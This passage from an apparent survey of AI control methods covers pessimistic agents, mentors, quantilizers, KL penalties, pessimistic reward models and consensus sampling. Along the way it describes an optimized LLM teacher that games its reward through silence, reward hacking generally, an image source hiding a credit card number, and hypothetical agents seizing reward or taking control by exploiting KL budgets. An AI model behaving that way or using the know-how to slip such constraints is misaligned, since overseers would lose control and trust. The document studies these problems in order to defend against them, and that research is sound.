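An agent that avoids novelty learns little by itself, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, as the boxed agent had. The mentor can be a person or a known-safe policy. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world-model at random, in proportion to the weights, and one guess about how the mentor behaves. It calculates the reward X that the mentor would collect if both were right. It then compares X with Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy, and asks if

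X > Y + Z,

where Z is a positive random number. It also asks whenever Y is 0, meaning that every option looks worthless in some kept model.

In the three-model example at β = 0.98, Y is 0.6. Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor would take the novel action, and that Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If the agent draws model A, X exceeds Y by 0.3, so it asks with probability 15%. If it draws B, it asks with probability 10%, and if it draws C, it doesn't ask. Overall, it asks about 14% of the time. Once the mentor has taken the novel action and received 0.9, the result contradicts model C, whose weight drops to zero. If A and B fit the result equally well, their weights rise to about 0.93 and 0.07. The agent then takes the novel action without help, even at β = 0.98.

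Demonstrations can therefore separate useful plans from takeovers without a rule that describes either. People can demonstrate useful new behavior, and a trustworthy mentor won't demonstrate a takeover. Unlike an overseer in MONA, the mentor also doesn't have to judge the agent's plans. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person watching an agent may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if that person would never carry it out.

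The method doesn't help with good plans that the mentor wouldn't try. If the agent expects the mentor to take the familiar action too, X is also 0.6, and the agent never asks the mentor. The agent would play a move like AlphaGo's Move 37 only if evidence from other games had made every model that predicted a loss unlikely enough.

### The theorem on respecting precedent

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let μ be the true world-model and E an event, such as the agent taking an action that causes a catastrophe. Let μ_E be a copy of μ that makes the same predictions until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. If w(μ_E) is the prior weight of this copy, then

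P(the agent is ever the first to cause E) ≤ (1 − β)/w(μ_E).

Cohen and Hutter write w(μ_E) as c_E × w(μ), where w(μ) is the prior weight of the true model and c_E is a constant that depends on the event. As β approaches 1, the bound approaches zero. The theorem does not cover the mentor, whose actions may still cause E.

The proof has four steps:

1. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
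2. The weight of the true model seldom falls far. The probability that it ever drops to a fraction 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. Because of the constant ratio, the same limit applies to μ_E.
3. The models that the agent discards weigh less than 1 − β in total, so it must keep any model heavier than that.
4. While the agent keeps μ_E, every policy that would cause E at once has a worst-case value of 0. The agent prefers any policy with a positive worst case, and if there is none, it asks the mentor.

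So the agent can cause E only if the weight of μ_E first falls to 1 − β or below, and step 2 limits the probability of that.

Suppose model C from the example is μ_E, with a prior weight of 0.03. At β = 0.98, the bound is 0.02/0.03, or 67%, which is a weak guarantee. The agent refuses the novel action today, but misleading observations could lower C's weight enough for the agent to discard it. Lowering the bound to 1% requires β = 0.9997. Events that take longer to describe require a β much closer to 1. If the true model has a weight of one half and each extra bit of description halves a model's weight, an event that takes 20 bits to describe gives μ_E a weight of about one in two million. A 1% bound then requires 1 − β to be about five billionths. Designers can increase the true model's weight by having the mentor choose every action for an initial period, but this doesn't change the penalty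 for describing the event.

Unlike a rulebook, the theorem doesn't require designers to define the event. They need only a limit on how much computation it takes to tell whether the event has happened, so that they can make the agent's set of world-models large enough to include μ_E. The theorem therefore applies even to catastrophes that nobody has thought of or would recognize at the time. Including μ_E also weakens the agent's incentive to prepare for such an event. As long as the agent keeps μ_E, no reward after E counts toward a plan's worst case, so causing E can't help with anything else the agent wants to do.

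The same generality also limits the agent's capability. For every simple catastrophe there are welcome events that are just as simple and unprecedented, such as the first cure of some disease. For each of these events, there is a model that matches the true one until the event happens and predicts zero reward afterwards. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid the catastrophe under this theorem will therefore probably leave those events to its mentor too.

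### Matching the mentor and surpassing it

Despite this caution, Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent, like the boxed one, eventually attains at least as much reward as its mentor, and that the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. They assume that the agent's world-models include the true one, that its guesses about the mentor's policy include the actual one, and that the real rewards never fall below some small positive number.

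Suppose the mentor's policy stayed better than the agent's. The agent would keep asking the mentor and observing the results of the mentor's actions. Models that predicted those results badly would lose weight, until every model the agent kept predicted them accurately. The mentor's policy would then have its true value even in the worst case, and since the agent maximizes the worst case, its own policy would have to be at least as good.

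A coin-flip example shows that the agent can do better than its mentor. Choosing heads earns a reward of 1, and choosing tails earns 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so it averages 3/4. The agent, whatever its β, chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so it averages more than 3/4. The mentor has often chosen heads, so the agent can improve on it without taking an unprecedented action.

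Cohen and Hutter include this example partly as a warning. They had wondered whether a very pessimistic agent would become indistinguishable from its mentor, and the example rules this out. An observer who was initially unsure whether the coin was fair would eventually become 99% certain it was biased, which would probably never happen if the mentor chose every action.

The observer's certainty is an unprecedented event, so for high β the agent probably won't be the one that causes it. The two results are compatible because of the exception for the mentor. An agent that favours heads can bring the record to a point where one more heads would convince the observer, and the mentor's next flip may land heads. Similarly, a human mentor who would never cause a catastrophe in ordinary circumstances could cause one in circumstances the agent had created, so designers have to trust the mentor in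 those circumstances too.

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that the agent would surpass a person at complicated work, though no theorem shows this. With β near 0, the agent plans using only its most probable world-model, which should be close to optimal, whereas people seem to act far from optimally. Unless performance drops suddenly as β rises, a more pessimistic agent should still do somewhat better than a person. They hesitantly suggest that people "very often" fail to notice and exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real, given what those people have observed. An agent with β = 0.99 could use those patterns.

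In his interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen adds that the results of ordinary human actions support many confident generalizations. He would still prefer developers to ignore all his designs for reward-seeking agents and stay with imitation learning. Pessimism is a proposal for developers who aren't satisfied with human-level performance. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen et al., shows that the same idea also works for imitators. Its imitator asks for another demonstration when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do.

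The argument about patterns is much weaker at the values of β that the safety theorem may require. If 1 − β is five billionths, the agent can rely only on patterns that are almost perfectly certain, and few generalizations in medicine or economics are. But the theorem's bound, though sufficient for safety, may not be necessary. In the camera example, a β of 0.9 was enough to stop the agent from seizing the reward, because the box hypothesis had substantial weight. An agent with β = 0.99 might therefore be both useful and safe in practice, though the theorem would guarantee very little about it.

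### What nobody has proved

Cohen and Hutter don't prove how much performance falls as β rises. At the extreme, the agent may keep so many models that for every possible action, at least one predicts zero reward, and the mentor then chooses every action. For any fixed β this ends eventually, but the theorems don't limit how long it takes. Some evidence suggests that unlimited pessimism hurts performance. Cohen and Hutter mention Chris Gaskett's 2003 finding that planning for the very worst outcome did more harm than good.

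They wanted guarantees that hold after a known number of steps, but they know of none for agents in fully general environments, except for limits on errors in predicting the results of actions the agent actually takes. Lost reward can't be limited in these environments because of traps, which are states an agent can't recover from. Other designs have a stronger long-run guarantee, that the agent eventually performs optimally, but it requires unsafe exploration.

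The agent also needs far too much computation to run. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm plans by going through every possible history up to a certain number of steps. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, it has to look 459 steps ahead. If each step has only ten possible combinations of action, observation and reward, there are 10⁴⁵⁹ histories, and the algorithm has to evaluate them under every model it keeps.

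A practical version needs a way to tell how uncertain a prediction is without much computation. Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives an error margin with each prediction, are a natural candidate, but their standard form takes time proportional to the cube of the number of data points. In his thesis, Cohen develops a version whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of points. For a million points, that reduces something like 10¹⁸ operations to tens of millions. When Hear This Idea interviewed him, he was still having trouble getting pessimistic reinforcement learning to work well in practice.

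### Why pessimism helps when the data are fixed

Most working versions of pessimism come from a different problem, offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent has to learn a policy from recorded data without trying anything out. A hospital might want to do this with patients' records. Pessimism is useful here even to designers who care only about reward.

Suppose the records include one familiar action that people took 1,000 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and 100 rare actions that people took once each. Each rare action has a 30% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns 0, so about 30 of them will have earned 1 on their only trial. An agent that trusts the averages picks one of those 30, expecting a reward of 1, but gets 0.3 on average.

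A pessimist compares the lowest plausible values instead. At 95% confidence, the familiar action is worth at least about 0.57, while an action that succeeded in its only trial might be worth as little as 0.05. The pessimist chooses the familiar action and earns twice as much as the agent without pessimism. This is consistent with the earlier inequality, since that agent could have chosen the familiar action too. It chose differently because picking the highest estimate tends to select the largest overestimate. The pessimist would have missed a rare action worth 0.9, if there had been one, but the records gave no reliable way to find it.

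Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) show in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* that an ordinary method may need data that are informative about every policy to be sure of finding a nearly optimal one, since it might overestimate any policy the data leave out. A pessimistic method can perform well without such complete data. They confirmed the analysis with experiments in a simple grid world and four miniature Atari games.

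### A world-model trained against the agent

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, built an early practical version with neural networks. One network is the agent's policy and the others form a world-model. Training alternates between improving the policy inside the world-model and changing the world-model to make that policy do worse. The world-model's training minimizes

λ × (the policy's value in the model) − (the log-probability of the recorded transitions).

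The second term keeps the model accurate about situations in the data. Outside the data that term has no effect, so even a small λ makes the model predict bad results there. This design replaces the search through a ranked list of models with an opponent that looks for one plausible model in which the current policy does badly. Cohen told Hear This Idea that he had been meaning to write a paper on a design like this and was glad when somebody else did.

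Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on twelve sets of recorded data from simulated walking and running robots. Its total score was 826.2, compared with 773.0 for the next best method. Without the adversarial training it scored 694.4, so pessimism raised the reward by about 19%. They ran three settings for each data set and reported whichever did best in the real environment, which a strictly offline method couldn't do. When they used a rule to choose the settings from offline training alone, the total was 785.5.

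Pessimism didn't help on some data sets, where the best setting was λ = 0, which turns it off. RAMBO also did worse than most of its rivals on data that included expert performances. On a set of maze tasks it scored 67.0, while the best method, which used no world-model, scored 378.0. The adversarial training probably didn't cause the low maze score, since RAMBO scored even lower, 45.8, without it.

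When a method becomes pessimistic may matter too. In a small test problem, a rival method that was pessimistic from the start of training often got stuck on a mediocre action. RAMBO, whose world-model starts out neutral and gradually becomes pessimistic, got stuck less often and earned an average reward of 1.49, compared with 1.41 for the rival.

The theory behind RAMBO guarantees that the learned policy will be nearly as good as any policy that the data cover well. Coverage plays the same role as precedent does for Cohen and Hutter's agent. There is no guarantee that RAMBO will match a brilliant policy that leads to situations missing from the data, and the adversarial model will probably predict poor results for such a policy. The robots in the experiments could not seize control of their reward, so the experiments are evidence about how much pessimism reduces performance, but not about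 how well it protects against takeover.

### Pessimistic reward models for language models

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model can learn to write poor answers that the reward model scores too highly. Developers usually counter this with a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model.

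*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward model itself pessimistic. Its method, PET, repeatedly samples 64 answers from a language model, picks the one that the reward model scores highest, and adjusts the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to an ordinary answer. The reward model must still predict the human choices in the data, so an answer keeps a high score only if the data support it.

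PET was tested on summarizing online posts, using language models with about a billion parameters. A larger language model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's summary.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without any protection, training ruined the model. Pessimism and the KL penalty prevented this about equally well, but using both was worse than using either alone. Xu and colleagues call this over-pessimism, because the penalty excludes good policies that the pessimistic reward model would have identified correctly. The model trained with pessimism alone had a KL divergence of 114.0 from its starting point, compared with 9.2 for the model trained with an ordinary reward model and the penalty. A policy can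 therefore move far from its starting point and remain good, so distance alone can't distinguish good policies from bad ones.

The advantage was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. The researchers knew the true reward for this task, which was the probability that a particular language model assigned to the tone being positive. PET reached 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for the best other method and 91.8% for ordinary training with a KL penalty.

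These results come from small models and short texts. PET's guarantee assumes that the reward model could represent the true reward, and it applies only to policies that the data cover. PET corrects overestimates of what people like, but it wouldn't by itself stop an agent that found a way to alter the reward model's output. Stopping such an agent would require pessimism about where the reward comes from.

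### Exploring with a safe policy to fall back on

An agent that learns only from fixed data can never find out whether its pessimism was justified. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that lets an agent explore while a cautious policy is available to take over. The cautious policy comes from a simulator or recorded data, and its role is similar to the mentor's.

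As with the delivery robot, designers limit cost, here with a budget for the discounted total. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost that would follow if the agent took the action and the cautious policy then took control. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy acts instead. Ignoring discounting, if the budget is 10 and the agent has used 6, it may take an action whose pessimistic estimate is 3, but not one whose estimate is 5. SOOPER gets this estimate by adding a penalty to the predicted cost wherever its world-model is uncertain, so it doesn't have to search for the worst model.

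The agent is optimistic about everything else. It plans inside its world-model, with a bonus for visiting situations that the model can't yet predict well. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to step in, and the agent receives only a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would go on to collect. This gives the agent a reason to look for better plans that never require the cautious policy. As the world-model improves, the penalty for uncertainty shrinks and more plans fit within the budget.

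Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the budget in expectation in every episode. They also prove that the total reward it loses, compared with the best policy within the budget, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode approaches zero. The theorems require reliable estimates of the model's uncertainty, smooth dynamics with known limits, and a cautious policy that is safe under every initially plausible model.

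In one experiment, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tires without hitting them. The cautious policy came from a simulator that didn't match the real car exactly. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned roughly twice as much reward as the cautious policy, and it stayed within the safety limit throughout training across five repetitions. It also stayed within the limits on five simulated tasks, where it performed at least as well as every rival method that met them.

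SOOPER gives up little reward because it can be pessimistic about only the cost. A novel route around the tires and a route into them differ in their predicted number of collisions, so the agent can try the first and refuse the second. To prevent takeover this way, designers would have to write down a cost that measures loss of human control, and Cohen and Hutter designed their agent for cases where nobody can write one. SOOPER also needs somebody to return the car to a starting position after each episode. Wendl and colleagues leave learning without such resets as an open problem.

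## Limited optimization around an imitator

SOOPER can search freely for reward because its designers have written down what counts as a collision. Designers who can't write down the danger can limit the search instead. They start from a base policy, usually an imitator of people, and let an optimizer choose among the actions that policy might take. The agent simply imitates if there is no optimization, but if optimization is unlimited, it takes the highest-scoring action the base policy could ever take, however unlikely. Designs between these extremes are meant to add more usefulness than risk.

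### Choosing from the best one percent

The simplest such design is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random, weighted by the base policy's probabilities. Drawing 100 actions from an imitator and taking the best has roughly the same effect as q = 0.01.

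Discarding the other actions multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes this as Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, where D(a) is the base policy's probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's. If action a does harm h(a), which is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ Σ D(a)h(a)/q.

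The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most the base policy's expected harm divided by q, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. If q is one in a trillion, the bound is one million, which is no limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

Suppose the utilities of the base policy's actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average is 0.5, and the best 1% lie between 0.99 and 1, so the quantilizer averages 0.995. Stronger optimization could add at most 0.005. Limiting optimization gives up more utility when excellent actions are rare. If utilities follow a bell curve, the best 1% average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, and the best trillionth about 7.2.

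A quantilizer can separate a useful plan from a takeover if people are much more likely to carry out the useful plan. In the earlier three-plan example, suppose the base policy picks the novel plan 1% of the time, seizes the reward one time in a million, and otherwise does ordinary work. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer picks the novel plan 99.99% of the time and the seizure 0.01%. But if the novel plan is also a one-in-a-million choice, the quantilizer almost always does ordinary work. Designers could lower q to two in a million, but then the quantilizer would seize the reward half the time.

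The guarantee also weakens when an agent quantilizes repeatedly, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each of ten actions with q = 0.01, a ten-step takeover can become up to 100¹⁰ times more likely than under the imitator. Quantilizing once over whole plans keeps the factor at 100, but the agent makes only one selection for the whole plan, instead of one per action.

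Carey shows that the guarantee holds if the stated reward only overestimates true performance, or underestimates it by a limited amount. But suppose half the demonstrations have hidden benefits of 100 and the other half have hidden costs of 100. These cancel out on average, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep exactly the half with hidden costs. Without any limit on hidden benefits and costs, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

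Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, each with a flawed reward. One rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a reinforcement learner trained on this reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the recorded attempts with the highest stated reward. They outperformed the reinforcement learners in all three games. With q = 0.01, they did substantially better than a plain imitator in the robot game, but somewhat worse in a driving game and a pinball game. The theoretical guarantee applied only in the pinball game.

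### The KL penalty

The KL penalty used on language models limits optimization more gradually than a quantilizer's cutoff. Developers train a policy π to maximize

expected reward − λ × KL(π‖base),

where KL(π‖base) is the average, over the actions π takes, of ln(π(a)/base(a)). With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that developers usually apply the reward at the end of an answer and spread the penalty over its tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes one at a time.

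*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) explains that the best policy under this penalty multiplies the base probability of each output by e^(reward/λ) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Lowering λ is like lowering q, but a quantilizer uses only the ranking of the rewards, whereas this policy also depends on their size.

That difference matters when one plan has a very large reward. Suppose the three plans earn 0.6, 0.8 and 1 per step for 1,000 steps, and we use the base policy that picks the novel plan 1% of the time. The table shows what each kind of optimization does.

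| Policy | Ordinary work | Novel plan | Seizing the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| KL penalty, λ = 60 | 78% | 22% | 0.06% |
| KL penalty, λ = 30 | 10% | 83% | 7% |
| KL penalty, λ = 15 | 0% | 2% | 98% |

No λ does as well as the quantilizer, because any penalty weak enough to make the novel plan likely makes the seizure fairly likely too. A fixed limit on KL divergence has a similar weakness. This quantilizer's divergence from the base policy is about 4.6 nats. A different policy with the same divergence could seize the reward about 38% of the time, because KL divergence is an average and doesn't cap how much more likely any one action becomes.

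The penalty rules out any output to which the base policy gives a probability of exactly zero, because a policy that might produce that output has infinite KL divergence from the base policy. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that language models rarely assign exactly zero to anything, although the probability of a long text may be extremely small.

Dandapanthula and colleagues show how optimization can magnify a rare error. Suppose one output in a million is bad and the reward model overrates every bad output by the same margin. The reward model looks accurate on ordinary samples, but once the margin divided by λ reaches about 13.8, half the trained model's outputs are bad. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore have experts label unusual outputs that optimization might favour, then correct the reward with those labels before training. In experiments on clinical notes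 and on flattery, this reduced reward hacking, whereas labelling the base model's ordinary outputs did not.

The danger also depends on how large the errors in the reward can get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if very large errors are common enough ("heavy-tailed"), some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. For example, raising the probability of an output from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds only about 0.02 nats of KL divergence from the base model. If the reward model overrates that output by a million, expected reward rises by about 1,000, yet the policy behaves as before 99.9% of the time. If the errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty on KL divergence can make the best policy as useful as designers like. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light-tailed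 errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

### What a learned imitator cannot rule out

So far we have assumed that the base policy has a known, small probability of doing harm. In practice, designers have only an imitator that has learned from the trusted policy's actions. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent can stay close to such an imitator without staying close to the people being imitated.

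Suppose a person would never press a certain button, but an imitator that is slightly uncertain about this presses it one time in a thousand. A policy that also presses it one time in a thousand has zero KL divergence from the imitator but infinite KL divergence from the person. Training can leave such a small probability in place because it barely affects the imitator's loss.

Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator that weighs every computer program that might describe the demonstrators, again halving a program's initial weight for each extra bit of length. Their main theorem concerns an event E that has just happened for the first time, and its proof runs as follows:

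1. Take any program that describes the demonstrators. Another program makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts actions that earn nearly the maximum reward.
2. The second program needs extra code to recognize E, specify the reward and search for a good policy. If this takes Δ bits, its initial weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no demonstration changes the ratio of their weights.
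4. When E happens, the imitator therefore still gives the programs of the second kind a combined weight of at least 2^(−Δ). Following the policy they predict costs at most Δ bits of KL divergence, or about 0.7Δ nats, for the rest of the agent's life.

In symbols, Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d, where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. U is the reward to be maximized, v is the total reward the policy aims for, ξ is the probability that the imitator's model gave to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The third term is the hardest to interpret, but v can be any value below the maximum, which leaves some freedom to keep the term small.

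Suppose Δ is 30 bits. Left to itself, the imitator would switch to the high-reward policy about once in a billion times, which is consistent with plain imitation being safe. An optimizer with a budget of 21 nats, slightly more than 30 bits, can make the switch certain. It can also wait for a suitable event before switching, imitating people perfectly and using none of its budget until then. If the only way to keep reward near its maximum is to take control from people, and the agent can work that out, the budget permits a takeover that no demonstrator would have attempted.

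A small enough budget would still help. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would raise a one-in-a-billion risk to at most one in 10 million. But designers would have to keep the total that small over the agent's whole life, without knowing Δ. After E, useful policies with short descriptions use little of the budget, in the same way as a takeover. The budget therefore doesn't distinguish between them, and the optimizer selects whichever has more reward.

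More demonstrations barely help, because their number doesn't appear in the bound. They can only make some simple events no longer unprecedented, and there are always more. The arrival of step one trillion, for instance, is easy to describe and has never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous training sets.

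Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, would make things worse. Total variation distance adds up the differences between two policies' probabilities. An agent allowed to shift 1% of its probability could put that entire 1% on a takeover, even if the base policy were the trusted policy itself and never attempted one. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize reward.

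The theorem is about an imitator that nobody could run, since no computer can weigh every program. Cohen and colleagues regard it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction, and conclude that better predictors may come closer to having the problem. Real neural networks may be more confident than this ideal predictor that people won't change abruptly, but that confidence would be a kind of error.

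### The silent teacher

To test whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral-8x7B, without further training, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's base policy. After each student reply, another model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

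A constant KL penalty per token didn't work well. Either the agent found a strategy with so much reward that the penalty hardly mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. The researchers instead built a network that couldn't exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, then discarded one of the four because it collected much less reward than the others.

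With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. Each empty reply counted as neutral and scored 0.5, and empty lines left room for many more replies. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in still more replies. With 10 nats, it used the same strategy with moderate success.

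With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base policy would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 teachers in the training data responded to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them, as the theory predicts.

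Optimization also made the teacher worse. GPT-3.5, a separate language model, compared pairs of conversations and rated the base model's better than the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time, and better than the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the total budget halved the budget per token, but the 10-nat agent was still silent about as often, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

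The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can easily redirect an imitator to simple behaviour that its demonstrators would rarely show. It doesn't test whether nearly optimal policies are simple in general, because silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded. It also didn't involve an unprecedented event or an agent capable of seizing anything.

### Later work on the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote that all the leading language models of the time used a KL penalty. Some developers have since dropped it for models that reason at length before answering. *DAPO* (2025), which describes one such training method, omits the penalty because these models move far from their starting point anyway. It also checks the final answer with a rule instead of using a learned reward model. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the base policy with a recent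 copy of the trained model, because the penalty would otherwise come to dominate training. Such resets undo the mathematical guarantee. If each round could make a harmful plan 100 times more likely, five rounds could make it 10 billion times more likely.

Resets may also help in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that they lead training to regions where the reward model is more accurate. The paper's method steers training toward such regions directly and outperformed a KL penalty in a range of experiments with language models.

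A strong penalty can also fail to make a model safer. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had already made reward hacking less common than in the base model. Strengthening the KL penalty removed that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty keeps the model close to the base model, including its faults, so it helps only if the base model behaves better than the model that training would otherwise produce.

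These papers study ordinary reward hacking. They are useful evidence about the penalty's everyday drawbacks, but they don't settle whether an advanced agent would exploit an imitator's uncertainty after something new happened.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose to keep the KL limit and replace the imitator. Their candidate comes from Cohen et al.'s *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which applies roughly the pessimistic planner's idea to predictions of a demonstrator rather than to rewards. The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by weight. It keeps a model if that model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of the model and all those ranked above it. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any kept model assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks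 the demonstrator to act.

Suppose the imitator keeps two models, A with a weight of 0.9 and B with 0.1.

| | Ordinary work | Novel plan | Seizing control | Asking for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 0.69 | 0.3 | 0.01 | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |

An optimizer can make the seizure certain if it is allowed to diverge from the ordinary imitator by 4.6 nats, but no finite limit on divergence from the pessimistic imitator would let it do so. The pessimistic imitator still gives the novel plan its full probability, because both models predict that the demonstrator would choose it fairly often.

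The imitator gives each action the minimum probability assigned by any model it keeps, so as long as the true model of the demonstrator is among them, it never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of the demonstrator. The probability that the imitator ever drops the true model is at most α divided by that model's initial weight. If the weight is one in a million, an α of one in 100 million gives at least 99% confidence that the true model is never dropped.

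Requests for help become rarer over time. Cohen et al. prove that the cubed probabilities of asking at each step have a finite expected sum, even over infinitely many steps. Their bound on that sum is enormous because it grows with 1/α³, but their simulation suggests that the actual total can be much smaller. In the simulation, an employee of a travel agency chose restaurants for three fussy clients, who would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the employee. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit in 20 runs.

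A second theorem limits how likely the imitator is to bring about an event that would have been very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. Making a disaster far less likely under the demonstrator may lower this limit only a little. Both theorems assume that the imitator's set of models includes a perfect description of the demonstrator. Cohen et al. concede that this assumption is unrealistic in many settings and that they have no general advice on estimating the weight needed to set α.

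The most obvious drawback is that the agent sometimes does not act. In the worst case, the kept models disagree so much that every action has probability zero. Designers can give unfinished plans a utility of zero, so the optimizer acts whenever its budget allows, but someone still has to be available to take over when it can't.

The design also limits how far an agent can surpass people. Suppose a demonstrator picks the better of two options half the time. An agent that always picks the better one diverges from the demonstrator by one bit, or 0.7 nats, per decision, which adds up to about 700 nats over 1,000 decisions. Designers can safely allow that much only if the demonstrator would never begin a takeover. If the demonstrator would begin one even once in a million times, 14 nats would be enough to make the agent certain to begin one. The limit also rules out any good plan that no demonstrator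 would try, just as it rules out a takeover that no demonstrator would begin. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman" performance from such an agent but have no plan for reaching the best possible performance.

They also don't know how to build it. The exact calculation is intractable, and no leading language model is trained in a way that resembles it. Several separately trained models might stand in for the set of kept models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on this where a catastrophe could happen, because the models might all omit the same possibility.

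### Sampling where several models agree

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that people can already run. It takes k models and assumes that s of them are safe, but does not require knowing which. A randomly chosen model generates an output, and the method then computes how likely each model was to produce that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these likelihoods divided by the average of all k. After R rejections, it gives no answer.

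An output that only one model finds likely will therefore probably be rejected. Kalai and colleagues prove that with up to R attempts, the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Raising R makes it less common to get no answer but weakens the guarantee. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the chance of no answer is at most 0.9^R. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 44 attempts, which also multiplies the limit on risk by 44.

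In a small test, one of three image sources invisibly hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would have produced such a picture a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never produced one. It gave no answer to 37% of the prompts with R = 1 and answered all of them with R = 4. The test was not a hard one, because the source that hid the number assigned a probability of 1 to its own pictures and so was easy to catch.

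Long texts are much harder for the method because two harmless language models may phrase the same answer so differently that each assigns the other's version an extremely low probability. The method would then almost never return an answer. It is better suited to short, constrained outputs, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. Kalai and colleagues accept that it may also discard the best answer, because "a lone 'genius' model could also be the malicious one."

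## Exploration where mistakes are irreversible

An agent that stays close to what people already do never finds out whether something untried would have worked better. To find out, it has to explore, which means passing up the action that looks best so far to learn what another one does. Theorists measure the reward lost during learning as regret, which is the total reward the best policy would have collected minus the total the agent collected. A good learning algorithm's regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so its average regret per step approaches zero.

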